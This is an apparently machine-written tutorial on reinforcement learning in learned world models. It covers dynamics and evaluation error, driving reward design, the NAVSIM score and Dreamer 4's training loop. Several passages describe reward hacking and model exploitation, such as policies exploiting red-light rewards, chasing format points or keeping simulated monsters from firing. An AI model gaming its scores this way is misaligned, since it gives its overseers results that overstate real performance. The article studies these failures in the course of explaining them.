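# Reinforcement learning from simulated evaluations in a world model

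## The learner, the world model and the evaluation functions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. The trials can happen in the real world. For example, a robot arm reaches for a cup, a sensor registers whether the arm grasped it, and an algorithm adjusts the arm's behaviour. The trials can also happen inside a second program, a world model, which predicts the result of each action, so the arm never touches a cup while it learns. Evaluation functions score the predicted outcomes on factors such as speed and damage, and the algorithm adjusts the behaviour to raise the expected total score. The quality of the learned behaviour depends on how closely this simulated reward matches the real objective, which is what the designers want the machine to do in the real world.

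### The vocabulary

For a delivery robot in a warehouse, the *state* is a description of the situation at one moment (position, speed, battery charge, where the shelves and the people are), and the *action* is whatever the robot does next, such as turning left. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, which training changes. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, often partly by chance, and a number called the *reward* records how good the step was. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) calls the old state, action, reward and new state together a *transition*. If the next state depends only on the present state and action, the set-up is a Markov decision process, which most of the theory assumes. Real robots rarely fit this exactly because a camera shows only part of the warehouse, so designers often give the policy a memory of earlier observations.

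An action that earns a reward now may lose a larger one later, so the learner maximises the sum of rewards over many steps. Later rewards usually count for less, because a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The *value* of a state under a given policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onwards, where the expectation is an average over chance.

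The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) steps, is a rough guide to how far ahead such a learner looks. With γ = 0.95 and steps of a tenth of a second, it is 20 steps, or two seconds. A car trained with those settings would weight a collision ten seconds away at about 0.6% of its full penalty. Few designers would accept that weighting if it were stated explicitly. The discount is therefore part of how outcomes are scored, even though it looks like a technical setting.

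*World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as a model that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state, or a run of future states. It adds that the prediction has to change in the right way when the action changes. A program that generates the same convincing video of the warehouse whether or not the robot brakes is of little use for training. Engineers can write a world model by hand from equations of motion, in which case it is usually called a simulator, or they can fit a neural network to recorded transitions. With either kind, the policy picks an action, the model predicts the next state, and the policy picks again. The resulting chain of actions and predicted outcomes is called a *rollout*.

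Evaluation functions then score the rollout. An evaluation function may be a simple formula, such as metres covered per second, or a neural network. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) describes systems in which a model that handles both images and text rates the generated video of a robot at work. A single frame may not be enough to judge some goals, such as Murphy's example from the video game Minecraft, "shear the sheep to obtain wool". Yang and many other researchers count the scoring part as a component of the world model, but it is useful to keep the name for the predicting part alone, because prediction and scoring go wrong for different reasons and need different repairs.

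### One objective, written twice

Let M stand for the real environment, and let r be the reward that the real objective would give each step. The worth of a policy π is then

J(π, M) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and the action at step t, and E is the average over chance. The policy supplies the actions and the real environment supplies the states. Training in a model puts estimates in place of both the environment and the reward. With hats for the estimates, the learner maximises

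J(π, M̂) = E[ r̂(s₀, a₀) + γ r̂(s₁, a₁) + γ² r̂(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where the states now come from the world model and r̂ from the evaluation functions. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, use this pair for environments without chance, and *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) gives the version with chance. Training raises the second number. The designers care about the first.

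Both formulas assume that the robot starts from the same situations in the model as in reality. Yang treats the mix of tasks and starting points as something to estimate from data too, which matters if, for example, the robot has practised only on last year's floor plan. The formulas also take r as a given function, whereas the people who commission a robot mostly rely on judgement. They can tell a good delivery from a bad one, but nobody has written down the rule. A computer can therefore evaluate the second formula on demand, but often the only way to evaluate the first is to run the policy and look at what happened. Murphy also notes that whether every goal amounts to maximising a sum of rewards depends on what one means by "goals".

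### Why anyone trains in a model

Learning by trial and error takes many trials. In board games, mathematics and competitive programming, each trial takes almost no time or resources, and Yang argues that this is why programs have surpassed people there. Trials in other fields can be much slower. A robot can't move faster than real time, training a model can take days as a single action in machine-learning engineering, and a scientific result can take months to validate. Trials can also be dangerous, because a half-trained policy makes bad mistakes, including when it is steering a vehicle. Yang points out that mistakes on a computer can do harm too, since a program practising on a live user account could move someone's money or do something irreversible.

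The Chinese company Baidu launched Apollo World, a world model for its driverless taxis, on 3 November 2026. In The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*, the company says the model can produce up to 100,000 km of simulated driving a day, about what one real test car with a safety driver covers in three years. This figure doesn't measure how closely the simulated kilometres resemble real ones.

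Copying human demonstrations would avoid trial and error, but demonstrations are expensive to collect, and according to Yang, policies that only imitate often fail on tasks unlike the ones they copied. Hand-built simulators have been the usual alternative, but their physics and rendered images differ from reality, and policies that do well in them frequently do worse in the real world. A model that learns from real recordings may match reality more closely, though it has the same gaps as the recordings.

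In 1990 Richard Sutton presented Dyna, a design that alternates between real steps and steps imagined with a learned model, and applies the same update rule to both. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, tested it on a maze of 54 squares with a reward only at the goal. With 100 imagined steps for every real one, the program had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip; without them it improved far more slowly. (His "evaluation function" is now called the value function.) In the same year, Jürgen Schmidhuber described a controller paired with a predictive neural network. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the best-known modern paper, *World Models* by Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), as a revival of that design with better tools. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in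 a scene from the video game Doom and trained a network to predict what would come next, including whether the player would die. They trained a small policy entirely inside those predictions and then moved it to the actual game, where it survived well past the threshold for solving the task. The Dreamer series of agents developed the approach further. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, reported that Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone, a task of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 does its reinforcement learning wholly inside the model, whereas Dyna also updated its policy on real experience.

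### Two routes through a warehouse

Suppose the delivery robot has two routes. The fast one scores 1 for speed and the slow one 0.6. Each route's total score is its speed score minus 5 times the probability that the robot is damaged. The fast route in fact causes damage 20% of the time and the slow one never does. The totals are therefore 1 − 5 × 0.2 = 0 for the fast route and 0.6 for the slow one, so the robot should take the slow route.

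If the world model predicts damage on the fast route only 2% of the time, the simulated score is 1 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.9, and the learner picks the fast route. The scoring rule is correct here, so the mistake comes from *dynamics error*, the difference between what the world model predicts and what would happen. The learner makes the same bad choice if the model predicts the true 20% but the evaluation function gives damage a weight of 1 instead of 5, because the fast route then scores 0.8. This mistake comes from *evaluation error*, the difference between the score an outcome receives and the score the real objective would give it.

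| Case | Predicted damage, fast route | Weight on damage | Score, fast route | Score, slow route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 20% | 5 | 0 | 0.6 | slow |
| Wrong model | 2% | 5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | fast |
| Wrong weight | 20% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | fast |
| Model off by half | 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | slow |
| Weight somewhat low | 20% | 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | slow |
| Both of the last two | 10% | 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | fast |

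The lower rows show that not every error matters. The fast route scores higher than the slow one only if the model predicts damage below 8%, so a model that predicts 10% is badly wrong but still leads to the right choice. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* starts from a similar observation, that an error in predicted transitions matters only through its effect on the value the policy relies on. In the last row, two errors that are each harmless alone produce the wrong choice together, so a team that checked the model with perfect weights, and the weights with a perfect model, would find no problem.

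The two errors look different on the real robot. If the model is wrong, the engineers expect damage on one trip in fifty but see it on one in five, which will be clear after a few dozen trips. If the weight is wrong, the robot breaks exactly as often as the model predicted, and it scores 0.8 both in simulation and on the warehouse floor. Comparing the two scores won't reveal this error, so someone has to look at the broken robots and judge that the damage is unacceptable.

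More data can correct dynamics error, but only if the policy goes where the model is wrong. In an early example, Sutton opened a shortcut in a maze after 3,000 steps. Of three versions of Dyna, only the one with a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time found the shortcut. Similarly, if a warehouse robot's model wrongly predicted disaster on a safe, fast route, the error would persist because the robot would never take that route.

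The effects of the two errors also grow at different rates as tasks get longer. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) bounds the gap between simulated and real value with one term for each error. The reward term grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the transition term grows roughly with the square of that number, because an early wrong state can spoil the reward at every later step. In the worst case, doubling the length of a task doubles the harm from mis-scoring and roughly quadruples the harm from misprediction.

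A learner also tends to find errors that inflate scores, because it searches for behaviours that score high in simulation, whether or not they are good. Researchers call this model exploitation when the error is in the dynamics and reward hacking when it is in the evaluation. In Ha and Schmidhuber's first attempts, the policy found a way of moving that kept the predicted monsters from ever firing, but the monsters in the actual game still fired.

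### What each kind of evidence can show

Theorems give the most general answers. Timor and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between J(π, M) and J(π, M̂), with separate terms for dynamics and reward error, that holds whenever their assumptions are met. A proof can't establish whether a given warehouse model meets those assumptions. The bound can also be loose. In their numerical checks, it was typically dozens of times larger than the actual gap.

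In software experiments the "real" environment is itself a program, such as Minecraft, so the real score is easy to measure and an experimenter can introduce one error at a time. Training in the exact game with a faulty reward isolates evaluation error, and training in a learned copy with the game's true reward isolates dynamics error. Such experiments can show that a failure happens and what causes it, but they are weaker evidence of how often it happens in physical environments, where there is friction, wear and bad weather.

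The most direct test is to compare simulated scores with real ones. Researchers score a set of policies in both the world model and reality, then check whether the two rankings agree. If both scores come from the same evaluation functions, agreement supports only the world model, because an error in the functions, such as the robot's wrong damage weight, affects both scores. The choice of policies also matters, because policies that never trained against the model have had no chance to exploit it.

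Trials on physical machines test policies under real physics, but usually on few tasks and with few runs. For example, *World-Gymnast* (2026) found that robot policies trained in a learned world model clearly beat policies trained in a hand-built simulator on three of four real tasks. This is good evidence about which training method works better, but it shows only rather indirectly how close the simulated scores were to the real ones.

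When the environment consists of people, as it does for a tutoring program, the world model has to predict how they will respond, which is probably harder than predicting how a robot arm moves. Trials with people test those predictions. They can also reveal evaluation errors that no instrument would detect, because participants can report whether they got what they wanted. But their ratings are also an imperfect measure, since a student may rate a lesson highly and learn little from it.

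## How evaluation factors are combined into one reward

The warehouse robot's score was its speed minus 5 times its chance of damage. Somebody had to choose speed and damage as the factors, find a way to measure each, and set the weight of 5.

### Where evaluation functions come from

In driving research, engineers write most evaluation functions by hand. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA driving simulator, lists small bonuses for each moment without a collision, penalties for jittery steering, and terms for heading, braking and reaching the goal. Such rules take little compute, but their weights can be hard to interpret. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), one driving policy learns from a reward whose coefficients range from 3 for a collision down to 0.000025 for each time step, and it isn't obvious how to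 check whether a value as small as 0.000025 is right. Very simple rules can also fail. *DriveMind* (2025) describes a reward that only penalizes collisions, under which the best strategy is often to stay parked.

When nobody can write the rule, people can label outcomes instead, and engineers train a neural network, called a reward model, on the labels. Because real crashes are expensive, *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) generates the outcomes in a learned world model. Its method, ReQueST, searches for four kinds of behaviour: those on which several copies of the reward model disagree, those with a very high predicted reward, those with a very low one, and those unlike anything labelled so far. A user marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The high-reward examples directly check for reward hacking, since one that looks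 bad to the user reveals an evaluation error before any policy acts on it.

In a simple navigation task, ReQueST's reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the resulting agent never entered one. Agents trained with methods that could only gather examples by acting in the training environment failed 75% of the time. However, the researchers had deliberately placed the trap far from where training began. The result is good evidence for ReQueST's search for examples, but it doesn't show how accurately people would label them, because the "user" was a program that looked up the true reward.

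In DROPJ, the method Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues present in *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, a person drives a car for about five minutes inside a learned model of a racing game, sometimes going off the road on purpose. A person then looks at pairs of clips and says whether each is safe and, if both are, which is better. The answer becomes a target for the reward model: 1 if the first clip wins because the second is unsafe, and 0.75 if it wins for another reason, such as covering more road. Compared with counting all reasons equally, this reduced the share of time on the grass from about 6% to almost nothing, but it also lowered the mean game score from about 2,420 to 2,100.

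The weights interacted once the researchers added potholes and other cars. Slightly lowering the weight on hitting cars also led to more potholes hit, because a collision often pushed the car into one. Adjusting the weight on one factor can therefore change the results on another.

People can also rate whole trajectories. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a planned path with up to three paths that human raters have scored, and bases the reward on how closely it matches them. The standard formula compares positions only at 3 and 5 seconds and takes the best match, so a policy could wander between those times or learn to follow whichever highly rated path was easiest. The training version compares positions every second and weights the raters' paths in a way the policy can't influence.

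A model that handles images and text can replace the human judge at much lower cost. *ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2026) uses such judges to score parts of a rubric, a weighted checklist. A language model asks a stakeholder about a task, such as preparing a spreadsheet, and then writes about a dozen criteria with weights that sum to 1. Each criterion gets a score between 0 and 1, and the weighted scores are added to give the total. Experts wrote reference rubrics for 219 tasks, with 2,601 criteria. Model judges assess 74% of the criteria, and ordinary code checks the rest.

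On 44 test tasks, the best of eight attempts scored 0.58 on average without a rubric, 0.74 with a rubric from the trained model and 0.81 with the reference rubric. Because the stakeholder was also a language model and the reference rubrics defined success, the experiment measures how well a model can recover preferences that already fit a weighted checklist, which is easier than recovering a real client's preferences. ARCANE grades finished work, but the same formula would apply to predicted outcomes.

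### The NAVSIM score

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a driving benchmark of the same name, and its score and a later extension are still the main measures in recent work such as *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026). The policy receives a real car's sensor recordings and plans the next four seconds. A hand-built simulator moves the car along the plan while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. The outcome then scores

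NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, define the five factors as follows:

- **NC**, no at-fault collision, is 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, 0.5 if it hits a static object such as a traffic cone, and 1 otherwise.
- **DAC**, drivable area compliance, is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area, and 1 otherwise.
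- **EP**, ego progress, is the distance the car covers along its route, divided by an estimate of the most it could have covered safely.
- **TTC**, time to collision, is 1 if the car always stays more than 0.9 seconds from a collision, assuming it holds its speed and heading, and 0 otherwise.
- **C**, comfort, is 1 if acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within limits based on human driving, and 0 otherwise.

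NC and DAC multiply the average of the other factors because the designers consider collisions and leaving the road unacceptable, however well the car does otherwise. If NC were instead part of the average with a weight of 5, a plan that hit a pedestrian but was otherwise perfect would score 12/17, or 0.71, rather than 0. Progress, safety margin and comfort are averaged because good drivers trade them against each other. For example, they accept less comfort when they brake hard for a dog and less progress when they slow down near a school.

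| Plan | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Cautious | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Jerky | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Near miss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Parked on a clear road | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Crash | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying the factors prevents a plan from offsetting a crash with progress in the same scene, but higher scores in other scenes can still offset it, because the benchmark averages over scenes and a reinforcement learner maximises expected reward. A bold plan that is perfect nine times in ten and crashes once scores 0.9 on average, while a cautious plan scores 0.83 every time, so the learner picks the bold plan. The cautious plan has the higher average only if the bold one crashes more than one time in six. This threshold follows from the 5/12 weight on progress and the 0.4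 of progress that the cautious plan gives up (5/12 × 0.4 = 1/6), and nobody chose it directly.

The weights came from an earlier rule-based planner and a 2023 competition. *NAVSIM* reports that equal weights would have left the top three places in its own 2024 competition unchanged. This suggests that the choice of weights matters little for ranking finished policies, but a policy that trains on the score can change its behaviour when a weight changes. In *ZTRS*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a policy directly on the extended score, using a fixed set of 16,384 trajectories. When they subtracted a further 0.2 for plans that departed too sharply from the previous plan, the score for smoothness between plans rose from 53.8 to 77.2 and the progress score fell from 89.3 to 84.1.

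*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) extends the NAVSIM score. The original left out traffic lights because unreliable labels often made the human driver appear to run a red one. The extended score multiplies four factors, including traffic lights and driving direction, and averages five, including lane keeping and two kinds of comfort. It also waives a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene, for example by crossing into the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. The extended score is less tolerant of crashes, partly because adding lane keeping and comfort reduced progress's share of the average, which is now 5/16. The cautious plan therefore scores 0.875, and the bold plan scores lower on average if it crashes more than one time in eight.

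### Sums, gates and hard constraints

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one factor can offset a loss on another. With a weight of 5 on damage, the warehouse robot can accept an extra 1% chance of damage in return for 0.05 of speed. A multiplicative gate such as NC prevents this trade-off within a single outcome. A hard constraint limits the probability of a bad outcome, for example by allowing only policies that crash on at most one trip in a million and picking the one with the most progress. No amount of progress can then justify exceeding that limit. But crashes below the limit don't lower a policy's score, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and if no policy meets the limit, none can be chosen.

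A designer might try to imitate a constraint by raising the weight on crashes until the crash rate is low enough. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, shows that sometimes no weight will work. Suppose a slow policy makes 0.5 progress and never crashes, a medium one makes 0.6 and crashes on 1% of trips, and a fast one makes 1.0 and crashes on 2%. If the limit is 1%, the medium policy is the best of the three. Now score each policy by its progress minus *c* times its crash rate. The medium policy beats the slow one only if *c* is below 10, and it beats the fast one only if *c* is above 40, so no value of *c* selects it. (Tossing a coin before each trip between slow and fast would do better still, with 0.75 progress at a 1% crash rate. A weighted sum never singles out that mixture either, because at *c* = 25 it merely ties with both of its parts.)

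Some of the clearest evidence for gates comes from training language models. In *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), a medical search agent earned points for correct answers and additional points for correct formatting. The format score climbed steadily while correctness showed no clear improvement. When format counted only for correct answers, both scores rose. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar failure and argues that changing the weights only moves the problem, because the learner can still collect the side rewards with a wrong answer. In principle, correct answers would still score highest if the side reward were small enough, but the QuarkMedSearch agent pursued the format points even though they were a small fraction of the total, presumably because they were the easiest to get.

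Gates make learning harder at the start, though. A model that fails the gate on every early attempt always scores 0, so its scores don't show which attempts were better. The driving reward in *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies progress by factors such as lane position, speed and comfort, but no factor can fall below 0.1, so progress always earns some reward unless the car collides or clearly leaves the road, which brings a flat −5. Masters and colleagues' reference rubrics include a group of criteria named "Gate", for basics such as whether the required file exists, but the formula adds these to the other criteria with 20–30% of the weight, so work that failed all of them could in principle still score 0.7.

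Neither gates nor constraints protect against dynamics error. With a 5% limit on damage, the warehouse robot would still take the fast route if its world model predicted 2% instead of the true 20%.

### Whether one number is enough

Scalarisation, which means combining several factors into one number, discards information. A score of 0.83 does not show whether the car was slow or jerky. *What Broke & Why* describes a run in which the total reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and only a separate measurement of accuracy revealed the problem. Engineers can avoid losing this information by recording every factor separately, but it is harder to decide whether the learner itself should use a single number.

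The argument for a single reward comes from utility theory. If a person can compare any two outcomes, never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and meets two further conditions on how they treat gambles, then a single function can reproduce all of their choices. A car can also take only one action at a time, so it needs some way to rank its options. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues suggest expressing every factor in money, as the expected change in net profit for everyone affected, so that the factors can be added without separate weights. The prices, including one for injuries, would then act as the weights, but people who know nothing about reinforcement learning can at least argue about prices.

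*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), by contrast, argues that driving objectives have an order of priority (safety before comfort, say), and that earlier systems couldn't make full use of this order because they combined the objectives into a weighted total. Its method keeps the order during learning and compares actions by the estimated distribution of their results. But if safety always comes first, removing a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash outweighs any amount of progress, so the car should never drive. A workable scheme needs a threshold below which a risk no longer counts, and choosing that threshold is much like choosing a weight.

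Real preferences may also violate the theory's assumptions. Masters and colleagues assume that a stakeholder's preferences are complete and never circular, but they also cite research in which realistic preferences systematically violate the second assumption. A car's stakeholders, such as passengers, pedestrians and regulators, also want different things, and Knox and colleagues point out that the right balance may vary by region. For one owner with a settled view of risk, a single number is probably enough in principle, though the right one is hard to write down in practice. When people disagree, combining their preferences into a single number also requires deciding how much each person's view counts, and few of them will look at where that decision is made.

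### An audit of published driving rewards

In 2021 Knox and colleagues examined the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, and wrote to the authors of ten of them for missing details. They proposed eight sanity checks. Four of these look for definite faults:

- The reward pays for a style of driving rather than for results, without any guarantee that this is harmless. Researchers call such payments reward shaping.
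- It ranks two trips in the opposite order to the one people would agree on.
- It tolerates more risk than people would.
- It has a loophole that a learner can exploit.

The remaining checks are warning signs: missing factors, factors that count the same thing twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the problem.

Thirteen of the 19 papers used reward shaping. In one, a penalty for lane changes would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. For nine papers, Knox and colleagues could compare a trip that ends in a crash halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the trip that crashed a higher total.

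To measure risk tolerance, the researchers calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked are worth the same. If a completed 10 km trip earns 100, a crash halfway earns −50 (50 for progress minus a penalty of 100), and a parked car earns 0, then driving breaks even when 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 0, where *p* is the chance of completing the trip. This gives *p* = 1/3, or two crashes for every completed trip, which is one crash every 10 km. Even under the strictest of the nine published rewards, driving breaks even at 4,666 times the crash rate the researchers estimated for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply, and the estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, but neither comes close to explaining a gap that large.

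All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. This may explain the low collision penalties. If a learner still crashes often, it learns never to move under a realistic penalty, so the designer lowers the penalty. The final value then reflects how well the learner drove when the designer chose it. Knox and colleagues recommend setting the true reward first. Training could then start with a smaller collision penalty and raise it to the true value as the policy improves.

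Even a single factor can be hard to define. If progress is the fraction of the route covered, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would prefer the second.

NAVSIM's score passes the first comparison, since a parked car gets 0.58 and a crash gets 0. But it does badly on risk tolerance, because an otherwise perfect policy could crash in 5 of 12 scenes, or about once every ten seconds of driving, and still score about as well as a parked car. The score was designed to compare planners, and it may do that well, but as a training reward it would need a much heavier penalty for crashes.

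### A simple reward at a larger scale

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, compared a composite driving reward with a much simpler one in CARLA. The composite reward came from an earlier system, Roach. It adds up terms for how close the car is to a desired speed, position and orientation, which hand-written driving rules work out at each moment. The simple reward for each step is

r = (percentage of the route completed in this step) × (soft penalties) − T

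A full route is worth 100 points. The soft penalties are multipliers that drop below 1 for faults such as speeding. A major infraction such as a collision ends the episode, so the car earns nothing for the rest of the route. The term T subtracts 1 more point for a collision or for running a red light.

The researchers trained policies on both rewards with the same algorithm and two mini-batch sizes (the number of recorded steps used for each policy update). The driving score ranges from 0 to 100, and each entry gives the mean and spread over five training runs.

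| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Simple | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The composite reward worked better with small batches because it gives a policy more guidance early in training. With large batches, its policies got stuck hardly driving on many routes, which still scored well on position and orientation. Policies trained with the simple reward improved as batch size increased, reaching a score of 64 with 300 million steps of experience and batches of 16,384.

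The composite reward also paid a car at a red light for every moment it stood still, because zero was then the correct speed. Some policies learned to exploit this by sitting through the short green phase and waiting for the next red. The simple reward can't be exploited this way because a route never contains more than 100 points.

This is good evidence against adding up many hints about how to drive, but weaker evidence that fewer factors are better. At the best batch size for each, the two rewards scored 38 and 34, a gap within the spread of the training runs. The final comparison, 64 against 22, was between the simple reward trained for 300 million steps and Roach trained for 10 million steps with its published settings. The collapse at 1,024 suggests that the composite reward couldn't have benefited from the extra steps, though the researchers only hypothesize about why the collapse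 happened. The driving score is also route completion multiplied by penalties, which is almost the same formula as the simple reward. A rule-based planner with inside information about the test scenarios still scored 73.

The simple reward also keeps most of the usual factors. Speeding, comfort, collisions and red lights either act as multipliers or end the episode, so the car can't get any reward from them without making progress. In a second simulator, nuPlan, the researchers had to add a term. Simulations there run for a fixed 15 seconds, so a car that finished its route early could get no more reward, and they gave it a small bonus for every further moment without an infraction. The resulting policy scored 91.3, the highest of the learned planners, while the best rule-based planner scored 92.8.

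The simple reward fails Knox and colleagues' first comparison because a crash halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points and a parked car earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty T small on purpose, so that an untrained policy wouldn't lose points for setting off. The final policy still hit pedestrians far less often than Roach did (a rate of 0.01 against 0.45), because a car that can drive safely earns the most by finishing its route. The small penalty matters when safe driving is impossible, such as in thick fog, because setting off would still earn more than staying parked.

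## How the policy is trained inside the model

A score for a predicted outcome doesn't show which of the many actions in a rollout led to it, or how much to change the policy in response. Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent, handles this by training a second network to estimate values and comparing each action's result with that estimate. World-Gymnast, the method for training robot arms in generated video, runs the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another.

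### Dreamer 4's three phases

Hafner and colleagues start from 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions. In the first phase, they train the world model. One network compresses each video frame into a much smaller set of numbers. A second network, a transformer (the design that most language models use), learns to predict the compressed form of the next frame from earlier frames and actions. During training, it receives noisy frames and has to recover the clean versions. To generate a new frame, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in four passes. The researchers also add a little noise to the earlier frames during generation, which makes later predictions less sensitive to small flaws in the model's output.

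The second phase adds *heads*, small networks that each make one kind of prediction from the transformer's internal state. The policy head predicts what the player will do, and the reward head predicts whether the player has just completed the task. There are 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a stone pickaxe, and the rewards come from events logged in the recordings. Both heads receive a label for the current task, but the part of the network that predicts frames does not. Otherwise the model might learn that diamonds tend to appear in clips labelled "mine diamond", and then predict a diamond because of the label rather than the player's actions.

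Completed tasks are rare in ordinary play, so half of the training clips in this phase are hand-picked sequences in which the player completed one. The policy head learns to imitate only these. The dynamics loss, the prediction error used to train the world model, applies only to the other half, a uniform sample of all play. Hafner and colleagues separate the two to avoid optimistic predictions. For example, the warehouse robot's fast route causes damage on 20% of trips. If half of the model's fast-route clips came from trips picked because the robot arrived intact, the model would learn a damage rate of 10%, and if all of them did, it would learn that the route is safe. Even though every clip would be genuine, the selection would create a dynamics error that makes risky actions look better than they are.

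The third phase is the reinforcement learning, and it repeats this loop:

1. The model takes a stretch of recorded play as its starting point.
2. The policy head picks an action and the world model generates what follows, again and again until the rollout ends.
3. The reward head scores every step, and a new value head estimates the value of every state.
4. The algorithm combines the rewards and values into a return for each step, and trains the value head to predict these returns.
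5. The algorithm makes actions that did better than expected more likely and the other actions less likely, with a penalty for moving away from the imitation policy.

Only the policy head and the value head change in this phase. The transformer stays frozen, so training can't raise the score by altering the predictions. Retraining the whole network helped slightly, but it took more computation and required continued use of the earlier losses to keep the model predicting properly.

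Dreamer 4 uses a discount factor of 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, or 17 seconds at 20 steps per second. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond, so a reward for the diamond alone would have practically no weight at the start of the game. To get around this, Dreamer 4 follows a fixed, human-written list of 25 prompts that begins with mining logs and ends with mining diamonds. Reinforcement learning improves how the agent carries out each prompt but doesn't change the list.

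### Combining rewards and value estimates

The simplest return would be the discounted sum of all the predicted rewards in the rollout. This ignores everything after the rollout ends, and it can vary a lot from one rollout to the next. Dreamer 4 uses the *λ-return* instead, which mixes predicted rewards with value estimates:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ cₜ [ (1 − λ) vₜ₊₁ + λ Rₜ₊₁ ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, vₜ₊₁ is the value head's estimate for the next state, and cₜ is 0 if the episode has ended and 1 otherwise. At the last step of the rollout, the return is just the value estimate. λ, between 0 and 1, controls the mixture. With λ = 0, each return combines one predicted reward with the value estimate for the next state, while with λ = 1 it combines every predicted reward up to the end of the rollout with the value estimate there.

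Suppose a rollout has three states with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5. The rewards are 0 and 1, and the value estimates are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4. The calculation runs backwards from the end:

- R₃ = 0.4
- R₂ = 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 1.36
- R₁ = 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.36) = 0.97

The *advantage* of an action is its return minus the value estimate for the state in which the policy took it. The first action has an advantage of 0.97 − 0.5 = 0.47 and the second has 1.36 − 0.8 = 0.56. The first action earned no reward, but it gets credit because it led to a state from which the second action earned a reward.

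Some printed versions of the formula, including the one in the Dreamer 4 paper, have vₜ in place of vₜ₊₁, presumably by mistake. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Dreamer 3, originally used the next state's value. So does *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026), which keeps Dreamer 3's policy training and changes only how the world model learns. Only the next state's value makes sense, because rₜ already accounts for the current step. With λ = 0, the version with vₜ would train vₜ towards rₜ + γvₜ. The two are equal only when vₜ is rₜ/(1 − γ), which would be the return if the current reward repeated forever. In the example, this version would give returns of 0.92 and 1.54.

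Training a value function on targets that contain its own estimates is called *bootstrapping*. It works because each target also contains some predicted reward, so information about rewards gradually spreads back to earlier states. But overestimates also spread back, and the policy moves towards states whose values the head overestimates. This error can occur even with a perfect world model and perfect evaluation functions, so it is separate from dynamics error and evaluation error. More training in the model usually reduces it, but not the other two.

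### The policy update and the behavioural prior

Dreamer 3 scales the returns to a standard range, then changes the probability of each action in proportion to its advantage. Dreamer 4 uses only the sign of the advantage. It splits the states in its rollouts into those where the action's advantage was positive or zero and those where it was negative, averages over each set, and gives the two averages equal weight. If 90 actions did better than expected and 10 did worse, each of the 10 counts nine times as much as each of the 90.

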